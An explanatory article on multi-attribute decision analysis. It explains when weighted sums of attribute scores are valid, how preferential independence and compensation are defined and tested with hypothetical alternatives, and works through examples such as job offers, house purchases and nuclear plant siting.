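# Testing preferential independence and the acceptance of compensation with hypothetical alternatives

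## What does an additive model assume, and why ask about invented alternatives?

Multi-attribute decision analysis is a set of methods for comparing options when the person choosing cares about several things and no option is best on all of them. Analysts have applied it to siting nuclear power stations, controlling forest pests and buying a flat. In the most common form, the analyst scores every option on each thing that matters, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. To find out whether the total reflects what the person wants, analysts ask the person to compare hypothetical options.

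A person's objectives, the things that matter to them, usually conflict. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, give the example of a region choosing its mix of coal, oil, gas, nuclear and solar power. Each mix has different consequences for the environment, health and cost, and no mix is best on all three. The editors saw "no magic formula" for such cases, so somebody has to decide how much to give up on one objective to gain on another.

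An attribute measures how well an option meets an objective. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, explains that objectives express what a person hopes for, while anyone can read the attributes off a description of the option. Some attributes have natural units, such as rent in dollars, while others need a scale made for the purpose. Bouyssou, in *Decisions with multiple attributes*, describes offices for rent partly by the services in the building, graded A for all facilities, B for telephone and fax only, and C for none. He also uses a proxy, the percentage of clients who live close by, in place of something harder to measure.

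A person with several job offers might compare them on three attributes: annual salary in euros, daily travel (one or two hours), and office days per week (one to five). An offer is then a short list, such as €50,000, one hour, three days. Some people want to be in the office every day and others hardly ever, so the description alone doesn't show which number of office days is better.

### Scores, weights and the sum

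For each attribute, the analyst builds a scale of scores. By convention, the worst level among the options gets 0 and the best gets 100 (or 1), and the person scores the levels in between. Equal changes in an attribute need not change the score equally. In Morton's example of a house purchase, the buyer minds a £40,000 rise in price more at the expensive end, so going from £180,000 to £220,000 lowers the score by 50 points, while going from £120,000 to £160,000 lowers it by only about 30.

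The total value of an option is then

V = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wn·vn

where v1 is the option's score on the first attribute, w1 is the weight of that attribute, and so on through all n attributes. For the job offers there would be three terms, one each for salary, travel and office days. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, set out the usual convention that the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so that an option with the worst level of everything totals 0 and an option with the best level of everything gets the highest possible total. The sum is a value function, meaning that one option gets at least as high a total as another exactly when the person finds it at least as good. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, call this additive form the central model of their field, and analysts have used it on a very large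 scale. Smith and Dyer mention a study from 1998 that rated 43 concepts for US Air Force systems on 134 attributes.

In Morton's house purchase, five houses are for sale. The table gives each house's level on four attributes, with the score in brackets, and its weighted total. The weights are 0.38 for price, 0.32 for closeness to the centre (zone A is the nearest), 0.11 for character and 0.19 for size.

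| House | Price | Zone | Character | Size in square feet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £220,000 (0) | A (100) | yes (100) | 600 (67) | 56 |
| 2 | £180,000 (50) | B (70) | yes (100) | 600 (67) | 65 |
| 3 | £130,000 (95) | C (0) | no (0) | 700 (100) | 55 |
| 4 | £120,000 (100) | C (0) | no (0) | 500 (0) | 38 |
| 5 | £180,000 (50) | B (70) | no (0) | 600 (67) | 54 |

House 2 ranks first, although it only ties for best on one attribute and is not the best on any other. House 4 is the cheapest but has no other advantage.

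The weights are the part that people most often misread. A weight is a rate of exchange between two scales of scores, each running from the worst level on offer to the best, so a weight of 0.38 for price does not mean that money matters a great deal to this buyer and character hardly at all. To find the weights, Morton asks the buyer to imagine a house with the worst level of everything (£220,000, zone C, no character, 500 square feet) and to rank the attributes by which they would first raise from worst to best. The buyer in the example picks price, then closeness, then size, then character. Next the buyer judges how much each improvement is worth as a fraction of the first one, giving 0.85 for closeness, 0.50 for size and 0.30 for character. Dividing these numbers, and the 1 for price, by their sum gives the weights used in the table.

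Because each number measures the worth of a particular improvement, it has to change when the improvement changes. Suppose the owner of House 1 cut the price to £180,000. The most expensive house would now cost £180,000, and the price scale would run from there to £120,000, a range that covered only 50 of the 100 points on the old scale. Each point on the new scale is worth half a point on the old one, so the number for price has to fall from 1 to 0.50. An analyst who left it at 1 would now rank House 3 above House 2, which is absurd, since neither the two houses nor the buyer's tastes have changed.

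This is why decision analysts dislike the question "how important is price to you?". Morton calls the question of whether saving money or saving lives is more important ill-formed, and contrasts it with asking how much one would pay for a safety feature that saves a stated number of lives. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, give the example of choosing among London flats that are all cramped. Space should get a small weight, even from a buyer who feels it is very important, because the flats differ little in size. They say that they refuse to answer direct questions about importance themselves.

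Most people will rate the importance of an attribute when asked, but their ratings ignore the range of outcomes. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer tested three ways of obtaining weights in two experiments and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range at all. Questions about definite improvements produce weights that respond more, though Morton and Fasolo note that these still change less than they should. Von Nitzsch and Weber had found the same shortfall with both methods they tried in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*.

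### Indifference and the two kinds of question

A person is indifferent between two alternatives when they consider neither better than the other. Indifference lets an analyst measure a trade-off, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as how much a person must gain on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another. Smith and Dyer describe a young doctor weighing academic posts who would be indifferent between $100,000 a year in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, with the cost of living already taken into account and the prestige of the two posts the same. For her, at that salary, being in Los Angeles instead of Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 a year.

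Analysts get such figures by asking two kinds of question. An indifference question leaves one level blank for the person to fill in. Suppose job offer A pays €50,000, with one hour of travel and three office days, and offer B has two hours of travel and three office days. At what salary would B be exactly as good as A? The answer minus €50,000 is the trade-off between salary and the second hour of travel. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, call this procedure matching.

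A choice question fills in every level and asks only which alternative is better. Suppose Offer A is the same as before, and Offer B now pays €54,000 with two hours of travel and three office days. A single answer gives less information here. Someone who picks A has shown that €4,000 is too little to make up for the extra hour, but not how much would be enough. So the analyst raises B's salary and asks again, lowering it if the person switches to B, until the person finds the two offers about equally good or the gap between "too little" and "more than enough" is small.

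In the volume by Bell and colleagues, MacCrimmon and Wehrung compare asking a person for the level outright with asking for a choice. Asking outright is quicker but harder for the person, who has to think up candidate figures and test each one, whereas in a choice the analyst supplies the figures. MacCrimmon and Wehrung thought this extra strain carried a high risk of unreliable answers. Tversky and colleagues explain that the standard theory of preference assumes both procedures reveal the same underlying order.

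One indifference answer is enough to fix the ratio of two weights. Go back to the houses, and take one that is cheap and small (£120,000, 500 square feet) and another that is dear and large (£220,000, 700 square feet), alike in everything else. The buyer prefers the cheap one. The analyst now raises its price step by step until the buyer no longer cares which of the two to have, and in Morton's example this happens at £180,000. At that point the two totals must be equal. The small house scores 50 on price and 0 on size, and the large one scores 0 on price and 100 on size, so

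50 × (weight of price) = 100 × (weight of size)

and size must have half the weight of price. That agrees with the 0.50 from the fairy godmother, as it should if the buyer is consistent.

### Why the alternatives are invented

The small house at £120,000 could be House 4, but the analyst made up its more expensive versions and the large house. The only 700-square-foot house for sale, House 3, costs £130,000, not £220,000. Asking only about real options would feel more natural to the person answering, but real options tend to differ on everything at once.

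Bouyssou takes an example from Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa in which a tenant compares five offices on five attributes: commuting time, share of clients close by, services, size and monthly cost. No two offices match on more than one attribute. Suppose the tenant prefers the second office to the third. The second has more clients nearby, better services and 200 more square feet, while the third has a shorter commute and costs $200 a month less. This preference is informative, but the two offices differ on all five attributes, so nobody could work out from it what five minutes of commuting are worth to the tenant.

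The analyst therefore invents an office to compare with the third one, which has a 20-minute commute and 70% of clients close by. The invented office is identical except that its commute is 25 minutes and its share of nearby clients is left blank. Asked what share would make the two equally good, the tenant says 78%. Since services, size and cost are the same for both, the tenant is trading only five more minutes of commute against eight more percentage points of nearby clients.

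The invented office can then replace the real one in the comparison. All the remaining offices now have a commute of 25 minutes, so the tenant can ignore commuting. A second exchange does the same for services. The tenant would pay $250 a month more to bring the invented office up to grade B, and would want $100 off the rent of the office with grade A if it dropped to B. The second office is now better than the altered version of the third on clients, size and cost, so the third can be eliminated. Two offices and three attributes remain, and the tenant has never had to judge more than two attributes at a time.

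MacCrimmon and Wehrung point out that hypothetical choices also let the analyst pick each new pair in light of earlier answers, and so ask about the most informative cases. They accept that people may think less carefully about hypothetical choices than real ones, which would give them a stronger motive to reveal their true preferences. But outside simple consumer purchases, an analyst can seldom offer real choices. For example, an analyst can't offer someone twenty real job contracts to see which ones they sign. Attribute levels that no actual option could reach, or that the person would never accept, aren't worth inventing because they only add to the work.

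Invented alternatives are most useful here because they let the analyst ask the same question twice with one thing changed. The two job offers above both had three office days. The analyst can set both to one day, or both to five, and ask again what salary would make up for the second hour of travel. Real offers would rarely come in such sets. Repeating the question helps test whether preferences are independent, meaning that the way a person trades some attributes against each other stays the same whatever the levels of the rest. Anyone who adds up weighted scores assumes this. They also assume compensation, which means that a large enough gain on one attribute can fully make up for a loss on another.

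## Why must preferences be independent before scores are added?

An analyst asks a job seeker what rise in salary would make up for a second hour of travel per office day. The answer is €1,200 if both offers require one office day a week and €6,000 if both require five. Both answers are sensible, since the job seeker would travel the extra hour once a week in the first case and five times in the second. But no weighted sum of scores for salary, travel and office days can reproduce both, whatever the weights and scales.

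### The definition

If the analyst fixes the levels of all attributes outside a group, the person can rank the combinations of levels within the group. The group is preferentially independent of the other attributes if this ranking stays the same whatever levels the analyst fixes.

Let (a, z) be an alternative with levels a on the attributes in a group and levels z on the rest. The group is preferentially independent if, whenever (a, z) is at least as good as (b, z) for one choice of z, (a, z′) is at least as good as (b, z′) for every other choice z′. Economists call this property separability, as Bergstrom does in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*.

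A single attribute is preferentially independent if the order of its levels stays the same whatever the levels of the other attributes. If someone prefers one hour of travel to two when the salary is €50,000 and there are three office days, they must also prefer it at every other salary and number of office days. Office days would fail this test for someone who likes the office but hates long journeys, and so wants five days there when the trip takes one hour but only one day when it takes two. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a meal, where most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their ranking of wines depends on the main course.

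For a pair of attributes, preferential independence also covers trade-offs. A ranking of salary and travel together includes ties, such as €50,000 with one hour of travel being as good as €56,000 with two. If the pair is preferentially independent, options that tie at five office days also tie at one. The preferences of the job seeker above violate this condition, although salary and travel may each be preferentially independent on their own.

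Attributes are mutually preferentially independent when every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest. With three attributes there are six groups to check, three single attributes and three pairs. With ten there are 1,022, not counting the empty group and the group of all ten.

Bouyssou and Pirlot use the term weak independence when only single attributes, not groups of them, pass the independence test. Weak independence is enough to justify discarding dominated options, but not adding scores. With it, an offer that is at least as good as another on every attribute and better on one is better overall.

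### Why the sum requires it

Suppose a weighted sum does describe the person's preferences. Fold each weight into its score, so that the value of an offer is v1(salary) + v2(travel) + v3(days). Now take two offers that both have three office days, one with salary s and travel t, the other with salary s′ and travel t′, and suppose the person finds the first at least as good. Then

v1(s) + v2(t) + v3(3) ≥ v1(s′) + v2(t′) + v3(3)

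The term for office days is the same on both sides, so it cancels:

v1(s) + v2(t) ≥ v1(s′) + v2(t′)

Adding v3(5) to both sides gives the comparison with five office days, and the preference is the same. The argument works for any values in place of 3 and 5 and for any choice of attributes to hold fixed, so every group of attributes must be preferentially independent. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, work through the same cancellation for two attributes and describe the result as the absence of any synergy between them.

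Scores that change unevenly, like those for house prices, can still be added because each curve of scores depends on only one attribute, but adding doesn't work if the curve for travel changes with the number of office days.

### A ranking that goes wrong

Suppose the job seeker ranks offers by salary minus €1,200 for each weekly hour of travel, where weekly hours are daily travel hours multiplied by office days per week. An offer of €50,000 with two hours of daily travel and three office days is then worth 50,000 − 1,200 × 2 × 3 = €42,800.

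Each attribute is preferentially independent of the others when tested on its own. More salary is always better, one hour of travel is always better than two, and fewer office days are always better because each one requires a trip. But the pair of salary and travel is not independent of office days, because this person needs an extra €1,200 a year per weekly office day to accept another hour of daily travel. An analyst who tested only single attributes would miss this.

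The analyst happens to ask about trade-offs with five office days in both offers, and so prices an hour of daily travel at €6,000. Now two real offers arrive. Job A pays €50,000 with two hours of travel, job B pays €47,000 with one hour, and both have the same number of office days. In the additive model the extra hour costs €6,000 and the extra salary is only €3,000, so B is ahead by €3,000 whatever the number of office days. The person's actual preferences look like this:

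| Office days a week | Worth of job A | Worth of job B | Better job, and by how much | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €47,600 | €45,800 | A by €1,800 | B by €3,000 |
| 2 | €45,200 | €44,600 | A by €600 | B by €3,000 |
| 3 | €42,800 | €43,400 | B by €600 | B by €3,000 |
| 4 | €40,400 | €42,200 | B by €1,800 | B by €3,000 |
| 5 | €38,000 | €41,000 | B by €3,000 | B by €3,000 |

With one office day the model ranks the wrong job first, and the error of €4,800 is larger than the difference in salary the person is trying to judge. Asking about trade-offs at a different number of days only changes which rows are wrong, because any additive model has to rank A and B the same way in all five rows. At two days, the analyst would value the hour at €2,400 and recommend A in every row, which is wrong from three days upwards.

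The trouble here comes from a product, but a product in a formula doesn't prove that preferences are dependent. Bergstrom gives the value function 1 + x + y + x·y for amounts x and y of two goods. It equals (1 + x)(1 + y), so its logarithm is the sum log(1 + x) + log(1 + y). Taking logarithms leaves the ranking unchanged, so the preferences are additive. This also works for travel and office days alone, because the person ranks combinations of the two by their product. It doesn't make the full model additive, because salary enters by subtraction and the logarithm of a difference doesn't split into separate terms.

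This kind of dependence is common when one attribute makes another more useful or more harmful. Bergstrom's commuter prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of gasoline, but with no gasoline she would probably prefer the bicycle. Here the amount of a third good changes even the order in which she ranks the other two.

### When independence is enough

The cancellation shows that a sum implies independence. An analyst needs the reverse, that independence implies a sum, because the analyst starts with the person's answers and builds the sum from them. The economist Gerard Debreu proved this in 1960, under certain conditions. In the reissued paper, *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, Debreu (2013) traces the mathematics to a result by Thomsen about three families of parallel straight lines in a plane. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky published a more general version in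 1971.

The theorem requires preferences to be complete (the person can compare any two alternatives) and transitive (if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c). At least three attributes must matter, meaning that the person cares about some change in the level of each. The attributes must also be mutually preferentially independent, and the levels must meet a condition on how finely spaced they are, which differs between the two versions of the theorem. If all these conditions hold, there are scores v1 to vn whose sum ranks the alternatives exactly as the person does.

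The scores are also unique, except that the analyst may add a separate constant to each attribute's scores and multiply all the scores by the same positive number. The worst level of each attribute can therefore be given 0 by convention, and the ratio between two attributes' weights has a definite meaning once the ranges are set.

Debreu's condition on levels was continuity. Each attribute must have an unbroken range of levels, as salary roughly does, and a small enough change in the levels must never reverse a clear preference. Krantz and his co-authors used solvability instead. Suppose offer Y is worse than offer X when Y pays €40,000 and better when it pays €60,000. Solvability requires some salary in between at which the two are exactly equal, so an indifference question has an answer whenever some answers are too low and others too high. They added an Archimedean condition, which requires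 that enough equal steps on an attribute, however small, cover any range, so no difference is infinitely large compared with another.

Restricted solvability doesn't require that enough of one attribute can make up for any loss on another. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a firm choosing between a project in the software market and one in the cocaine market that would wreck its public image. A stronger version of solvability would require some level of profit that made the cocaine project just as good, but the restricted version allows that no profit may be high enough.

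An analyst cannot test continuity directly, because a person gives only finitely many answers. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, finds this harmless when continuity is assumed alone, but not when it is combined with other conditions. He gives an example where the observations contradict none of the conditions taken singly but do contradict the combination. He thinks the 1971 version is somewhat clearer on this point, because at least its Archimedean condition is purely technical.

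The job offers don't quite meet the solvability condition as stated, since daily travel is either one hour or two and office days are whole numbers. Abdellaoui and Gonzales point to extensions that require solvability for only a few attributes, though these are harder to use. Salary can vary in small steps, so the gaps in the other attributes don't necessarily rule out adding scores.

Preferential independence alone does not guarantee that a sum of scores can represent someone's preferences. Suppose a person always takes the job with the shorter journey, however small the difference, and uses salary only to break ties. Their ranking of any group of attributes does not depend on the levels of the others, so they pass every test of preferential independence. Yet no increase in salary makes up for a longer journey, and if both attributes vary continuously, no sum of scores can represent these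 preferences. Acceptance of compensation must therefore be tested separately.

### What goes wrong with two attributes

With only two attributes, mutual preferential independence is a very weak requirement. The only groups to check are the two single attributes, and anyone who always wants more of both meets the requirement.

Bergstrom's counterexample is a person who ranks amounts x and y of two goods by x + y + x·y². More of either good is always better. Now look at four bundles, writing the amount of x first. The bundles (1, 1) and (3, 0) both come to 3, so they tie. The bundles (3, 2) and (8, 1) both come to 17, so they tie as well. If the preferences were additive, these ties would mean

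v1(1) + v2(1) = v1(3) + v2(0)

v1(3) + v2(2) = v1(8) + v2(1)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves v1(1) + v2(2) = v1(8) + v2(0), so (1, 2) and (8, 0) would also have to tie. But their totals are 7 and 8. Rescaling the total can't fix this, because it never creates or removes a tie.

For two attributes the theorem therefore needs an extra requirement, the Thomsen condition, which is that two ties of this pattern always bring the third with them. With three or more attributes that matter, analysts can drop it, and a short argument shows why. Suppose the person also cares about money, that every pair among x, y and money is preferentially independent, and that the rise in x from 1 to 3 is worth €100. Since (1, 1) ties with (3, 0), the fall in y from 1 to 0 must cost €100 as well. Now start from (1, 2) and make three exchanges:

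1. Raise x from 1 to 3 and take away €100. The person is indifferent, because the trade-off between x and money doesn't depend on y.
2. Replace (3, 2) with (8, 1). The person is indifferent, because those bundles tie whatever the amount of money.
3. Lower y from 1 to 0 and give back the €100. The person is indifferent, because the trade-off between y and money doesn't depend on x.

The person now has (8, 0) and the original amount of money, and has been indifferent at every step. So (1, 2) and (8, 0) tie, and nobody whose pairs are all independent could rank the two goods by x + y + x·y², which scores them 7 and 8. The argument needs solvability at the first step, where some sum of money has to match the rise in x exactly.

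Coarse levels cause another difficulty, even without ties. Bouyssou and Pirlot take two attributes with three levels each, a, b, c and d, e, f, and rank the nine combinations from best to worst as ad, bd, ae, af, be, cd, ce, bf, cf. Both attributes are independent, because a always beats b and b always beats c, and likewise for d, e and f. Since af ranks above be, and be above cd, af must exceed cd in any sum of scores. But bd ranks above ae, and ce above bf, and adding these two inequalities makes cd exceed af. This contradiction rules out a sum, and the Thomsen condition can't detect it because the ranking contains no ties. For a short list of levels, the analyst can instead use a linear programme to look for scores that fit every stated comparison. If none exist, the preferences aren't additive.

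### How many pairs an analyst has to check

With ten attributes, checking all 1,022 groups is impractical, but checking the pairs is enough. If every pair is preferentially independent, so are every single attribute and every larger group. Ten attributes therefore need only 45 checks, and n attributes need n(n − 1)/2.

The economist W. M. Gorman cut it further in 1968. His theorem concerns two groups that overlap, meaning that they share at least one attribute and neither contains the other. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, restates it and proves a counterpart for preferences between gambles. If both groups are preferentially independent, then so are

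- the attributes in either group,
- the attributes in both groups,
- the attributes in exactly one of the groups,
- what remains of each group after removing the shared attributes.

For the job offers, the pair of salary and travel overlaps with the pair of salary and office days, since both include salary. If both pairs pass, then salary, travel and office days each pass alone. The pair of travel and office days also passes, because each of its members belongs to exactly one of the two tested pairs, so two checks settle all six groups.

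Gorman's theorem can also show that a pair is not independent. In the example with weekly hours, the pair of travel and office days is independent of salary, since the person ranks it by weekly hours alone. The pair of salary and travel is not independent of office days. The pair of salary and office days therefore can't be independent of travel, because the theorem would then make salary and travel independent of office days. A direct calculation gives the same result, since this person needs €1,200 more salary to accept an extra office day with one hour of travel and €2,400 more with two.

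With ten attributes, the analyst can pair salary with each of the other nine. Any two of these pairs share salary, so if both are independent, the pair formed by their other two attributes must be too. Nine successful checks therefore establish the independence of the other 36 pairs, and combining overlapping pairs extends the result to every larger group. A chain that pairs the first attribute with the second, the second with the third and so on also works. In general, n − 1 pairs are enough if they connect all the attributes. For the Air Force model with 134 attributes, the analyst would check 133 pairs instead of 8,911.

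An analyst could also test ten groups of nine attributes, each time changing the fixed level of the remaining attribute. Wakker defines independence this way. But the person would then be comparing alternatives that may differ on nine attributes at once, and hypothetical alternatives are meant to avoid such comparisons.

Testing only some of the pairs is risky when answers contain errors. If the analyst wrongly passes the pair of salary and travel, the mistake carries over to the eight other pairs that include travel, which nobody has checked separately.

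Gorman's theorem also needs the strict form of the definition. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the theorem fails when the groups satisfy only a looser, nonstrict version. Roughly, the nonstrict version lets a preference become indifference when the fixed levels change, so long as it doesn't reverse. The job offers would have this problem if they included a fully remote job, because the length of the journey makes no difference with no office days, while a shorter journey is better with one or more. Travel, taken as a single attribute, would then fail the strict definition.

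### Dependent preferences and correlated attributes

Preferential independence is unrelated to statistical independence, which means that knowing one quantity gives no information about another. Among the five houses in Morton's example, the nearest is the most expensive and the two furthest out are the cheapest, so price and closeness are strongly correlated. The buyer's trade-off between price and closeness can still be the same for a large house as for a small one, and an additive model can be sound.

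Preferences can also be dependent when the attributes are uncorrelated. Suppose an analyst lists all thirty offers that combine three salaries, two travel times and five numbers of office days. The attributes are uncorrelated across these offers, because each level of one occurs equally often with each level of the others. The person who counts weekly hours of travel still has dependent preferences. Because this dependence is a fact about what the person wants, the analyst can detect it only from comparisons that the person makes, not from more data about the offers.

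Loose use of the word "independence" has caused trouble in research too. Some designers of evaluation systems used fuzzy integrals, formulas that can give a group of attributes more or less weight than its members' separate weights add up to, and wrote that these models, unlike a weighted sum, did not need to assume independence. In *Choquet 積分モデルと多属性効用理論* ("The Choquet integral model and multi-attribute utility theory"), Murofushi worked out that the kind of independence they could mean is mutual preferential independence.

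Causal and logical links can make some combinations of levels impossible, but the theorems of Debreu and Gorman assume the full set of combinations. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, point out that how much of a durable good someone can consume later depends on how much they use now, and that a harvest depends on the weather. They argue that it seems nonsensical to ask for preferences about combinations that couldn't exist, as opposed to ones that merely happen to be unavailable. Their own theorem doesn't require the full set. Abdellaoui and Gonzales, by contrast, accept any outcome a person can imagine, even one that is far from possible.

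For most pairs of job offers, the more relaxed view is good enough. A job that pays €80,000 for one office day and a short journey may be rare, but anyone can picture it. The objection matters when one attribute is defined by others. If an analyst listed daily travel, office days and weekly hours of travel as separate attributes, nobody could change daily travel while holding the other two fixed, so the question would have no answer, however simple the person's preferences.

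Correlations that people have noticed among real alternatives can still distort their answers. A job seeker who has noticed that highly paid jobs usually involve long evenings may assume the same of any invented offer with a high salary. The answers could then make it seem that the trade-off between travel and office days depends on salary, when it really depends on free time, which the description left out.

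## Which questions test preferential independence?

To test whether a pair of attributes is preferentially independent, an analyst finds two alternatives that the person considers equally good. The analyst then changes the remaining attributes to new levels, the same in both alternatives, and asks whether the two are still equally good. If the pair is independent, the answer is always yes. The procedure goes back to Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, which covers choices between certain outcomes in the chapter *Tradeoffs Under Certainty* (2014 in the online edition).

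### The questions for one pair

For the job offers, an analyst might start with the pair of salary and travel, which leaves office days as the remaining attribute.

1. Set office days at a poor level. For someone who dislikes the journey, that is five days a week.
2. Find a tie. "Job A pays €50,000 and takes two hours of travel per office day. Job B takes one hour. Both require five office days a week. What would job B have to pay for you to find the two equally good?"
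3. Move office days to a good level and leave everything else alone. "Now suppose both jobs require only one office day a week. Job A still pays €50,000 with two hours of travel, and job B pays the salary you just named with one hour. Is one of them better, or are they equally good?"
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from another starting point, such as a salary of €70,000, and try office days at a level in between.
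5. Ask the general question. "Would the number of office days ever change how much salary you would give up for a shorter journey?"

The question in step 3 offers all three answers because "Are they still equally good?" on its own invites a yes.

The job seeker who counts €1,200 against a job for each weekly hour of travel answers €44,000 at step 2, which makes both jobs worth €38,000. At step 3, with one office day, job A is worth €47,600 and job B only €42,800, so the job seeker prefers A. Only the office days have changed, so the pair fails the test and the analyst can skip the last two steps. To measure how much the trade-off has changed, the analyst can repeat the question from step 2 with one office day, and the job seeker now answers €48,800.

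Someone who would give up €6,000 for the shorter journey, no matter how often they had to make it, would call the jobs equally good both times. The analyst would then go on to step 4, because independence requires every tie to hold and the analyst has confirmed only one so far.

Testing the other two pairs helps to locate the trouble. The table gives the same job seeker's answers.

| Pair tested | Tie found | Change to both offers | Answer after the change |
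|---|---|---|---|
| Salary and travel | €50,000 with 2 hours = €44,000 with 1 hour (both 5 office days) | 1 office day | The €50,000 job is better |
| Salary and office days | €50,000 with 5 days = €40,400 with 1 day (both 2 hours) | 1 hour of travel | The €50,000 job is better |
| Travel and office days | 1 hour with 4 days = 2 hours with 2 days (both €40,000) | €80,000 | Still equally good |

Only travel and office days, as a pair, pass the test. An analyst can then suspect that the person treats those two attributes as a single quantity, in this case weekly hours of travel.

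### A trade-off may change with its own attributes

Salary and travel can be preferentially independent of office days even if the trade-off between them varies with salary. Suppose another job seeker would always give up 12% of salary for the shorter journey, which is €6,000 at a salary of €50,000 and €12,000 at €100,000. If the number of office days doesn't change that percentage, independence holds. The analyst can represent these preferences with a salary score that rises with the logarithm of salary.

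Harvey (1987), in *Special Conditions on Tradeoffs*, gives the example of a society weighing energy costs against air quality. A richer society would probably pay more for the same improvement in air quality because it can better afford it. Harvey distinguishes this effect from the condition for adding scores across three or more attributes, which he credits to Debreu. That condition only requires that the trade-off between two attributes not change with the levels of the others.

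The analyst therefore needs a new tie for each new starting salary in step 4. Comparing the €6,000 from the first round with a €12,000 from the second would wrongly suggest that the pair fails the test. Analysts do sometimes want to know whether a trade-off is the same at every starting level, because if this is true of money, its score rises in a straight line. *Preference Conditions for Multiattribute Value Functions* presents a procedure for testing conditions strong enough to give the value function a simple formula. Preferences can fail such a test and still be additive.

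### Which levels to ask about

Ralph Keeney and Keshavan Nair, writing in the volume by Bell and colleagues, describe a real use of the test. Their team at the consulting firm Woodward-Clyde compared sites for a nuclear power station in the Pacific Northwest. The team rated each site on six attributes, including harm to salmon and how much more the site would cost per year than the cheapest one.

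For this pair, the team began with the other four attributes at their best levels. They compared a site that cost an extra $40 million a year and killed no fish with one that killed all the fish in a stream of 100,000, and asked how much extra the second site could cost a year for the two to be equally good. Their answer was $20 million, so saving the fish was worth $20 million a year. They got the same figure with the other four attributes at their worst levels. After trying other points and other pairs, they concluded that no trade-off between two attributes depended on the levels of the others.

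The team started with good levels and moved to poor ones, which tests the same thing as the opposite order. Extreme levels are a sensible choice, because a trade-off that rises or falls steadily as another attribute changes will differ most between the two ends. But it may not change steadily. For example, a job seeker who had to be in the office five days a week might rent a room nearby and make the journey only once a week. She would also make it once with one office day, but three times with three, because she would then commute. A shorter journey would be worth €1,200 to her with one or five office days, and €3,600 with three. She would pass a test at one and five days, and the analyst would find the problem only by asking about the levels between them.

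Changing all the remaining attributes at once, as Keeney and Nair did with four of them, can also hide a dependence if two effects cancel. For example, going from five office days to one makes a shorter journey less valuable, but finishing work at three o'clock instead of seven might make it more valuable to a parent, who could spend the saved hour with the children. If the analyst makes both changes together, the trade-off may stay almost the same. Changing one attribute at a time avoids this but takes more questions.

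The siting team avoided one failure of preferential independence by combining the percentage of salmon killed and the number of fish in the stream into one score, which they then tested. They needed both measures because they thought that losing 2,000 fish from a stream of 2,000 was worse than losing 2,000 from a stream of 50,000. On the scale they fitted, killing every fish in a stream of 50,000 counts for about 60% as much as killing every fish in a stream of 100,000. If they had listed the two measures as separate attributes, the amount worth paying to cut the percentage would have depended on the number of fish in the stream, so cost and percentage would have failed the test as a pair.

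### Asking only for choices

In steps 2 and 3 the person names one figure and then only says which job is better. An analyst can also test independence without asking for that figure. Suppose job A pays €50,000 with two hours of travel and job B pays €47,000 with one hour. Our job seeker picks B when both jobs require five office days and A when both require one. This reversal is enough to show that salary and travel time aren't preferentially independent of office days.

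The test works only if the difference in salary falls between the two trade-offs, here €1,200 and €6,000. If job B paid €40,000, the job seeker would pick A both times, and if it paid €49,500, they would pick B both times. An analyst who saw no reversal would have to try other salaries before drawing a conclusion. Starting from a tie is more efficient, because even a small shift in the trade-off then makes one of the jobs better.

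The drawback is that a tie can be wrong. Bouyssou and Pirlot consider judgements of indifference less firmly established than judgements of preference. Suppose someone whose trade-off is always €6,000 carelessly answers €43,000 at step 2. At step 3 they will prefer job A, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that office days matter to the trade-off. To guard against this, the analyst can first ask the person to choose between the two jobs with five office days. If they prefer A, they misjudged the tie, and the analyst can correct it before changing the office days.

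### When there are only two attributes

If the person cares about only two attributes, the analyst has no third one to change. The analyst first checks whether each attribute is preferentially independent of the other, which takes only choice questions. The gourmet whose choice of wine depends on the main course fails this check.

Morton describes a buyer who would use extra space for parties if the house were cheap. If it were expensive, the buyer would have no money left for parties, and the extra space would only mean more cleaning. On a literal reading, this buyer prefers the larger of two houses when both have the same low price, and the smaller when both have the same high price. Two choice questions, one at each price, are enough to show this.

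Preferences that pass this check may still not be additive, so the analyst goes on to the Thomsen condition, the requirement about three ties from the previous section. Analysts also speak of testing for corresponding trade-offs. For levels x1, x2, x3 of one attribute and y1, y2, y3 of the other, the condition is

if (x1, y2) ~ (x2, y1) and (x2, y3) ~ (x3, y2), then (x1, y3) ~ (x3, y1)

where ~ means "is as good as". Take an employee choosing among packages of extra holiday and a travel allowance. The analyst needs two indifference questions and one choice question.

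1. "Package A has no extra holiday. Package B has one extra week and no allowance. What allowance would make A as good as B?" The employee says €1,000.
2. "Package C has one extra week. Package D has two extra weeks and an allowance of €1,000. What allowance would make C as good as D?" The employee says €3,000.
3. "Package E has no extra holiday and an allowance of €3,000. Package F has two extra weeks and no allowance. Is one better, or are they equally good?"

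If the employee's preferences are additive, the first week is worth the first €1,000 and the second week is worth the increase from €1,000 to €3,000, so the employee must be indifferent between packages E and F.

Suppose that the employee values x weeks of holiday and an allowance of y thousand euros at x + y + x²y. More of either is always better, so each attribute is preferentially independent of the other. Packages A and B are both worth 1, and C and D are both worth 7, but the employee prefers E, worth 3, to F, worth 2. The x²y term makes an allowance more valuable to somebody who has time to travel, and no sum of a score for holiday and a score for money can represent these preferences.

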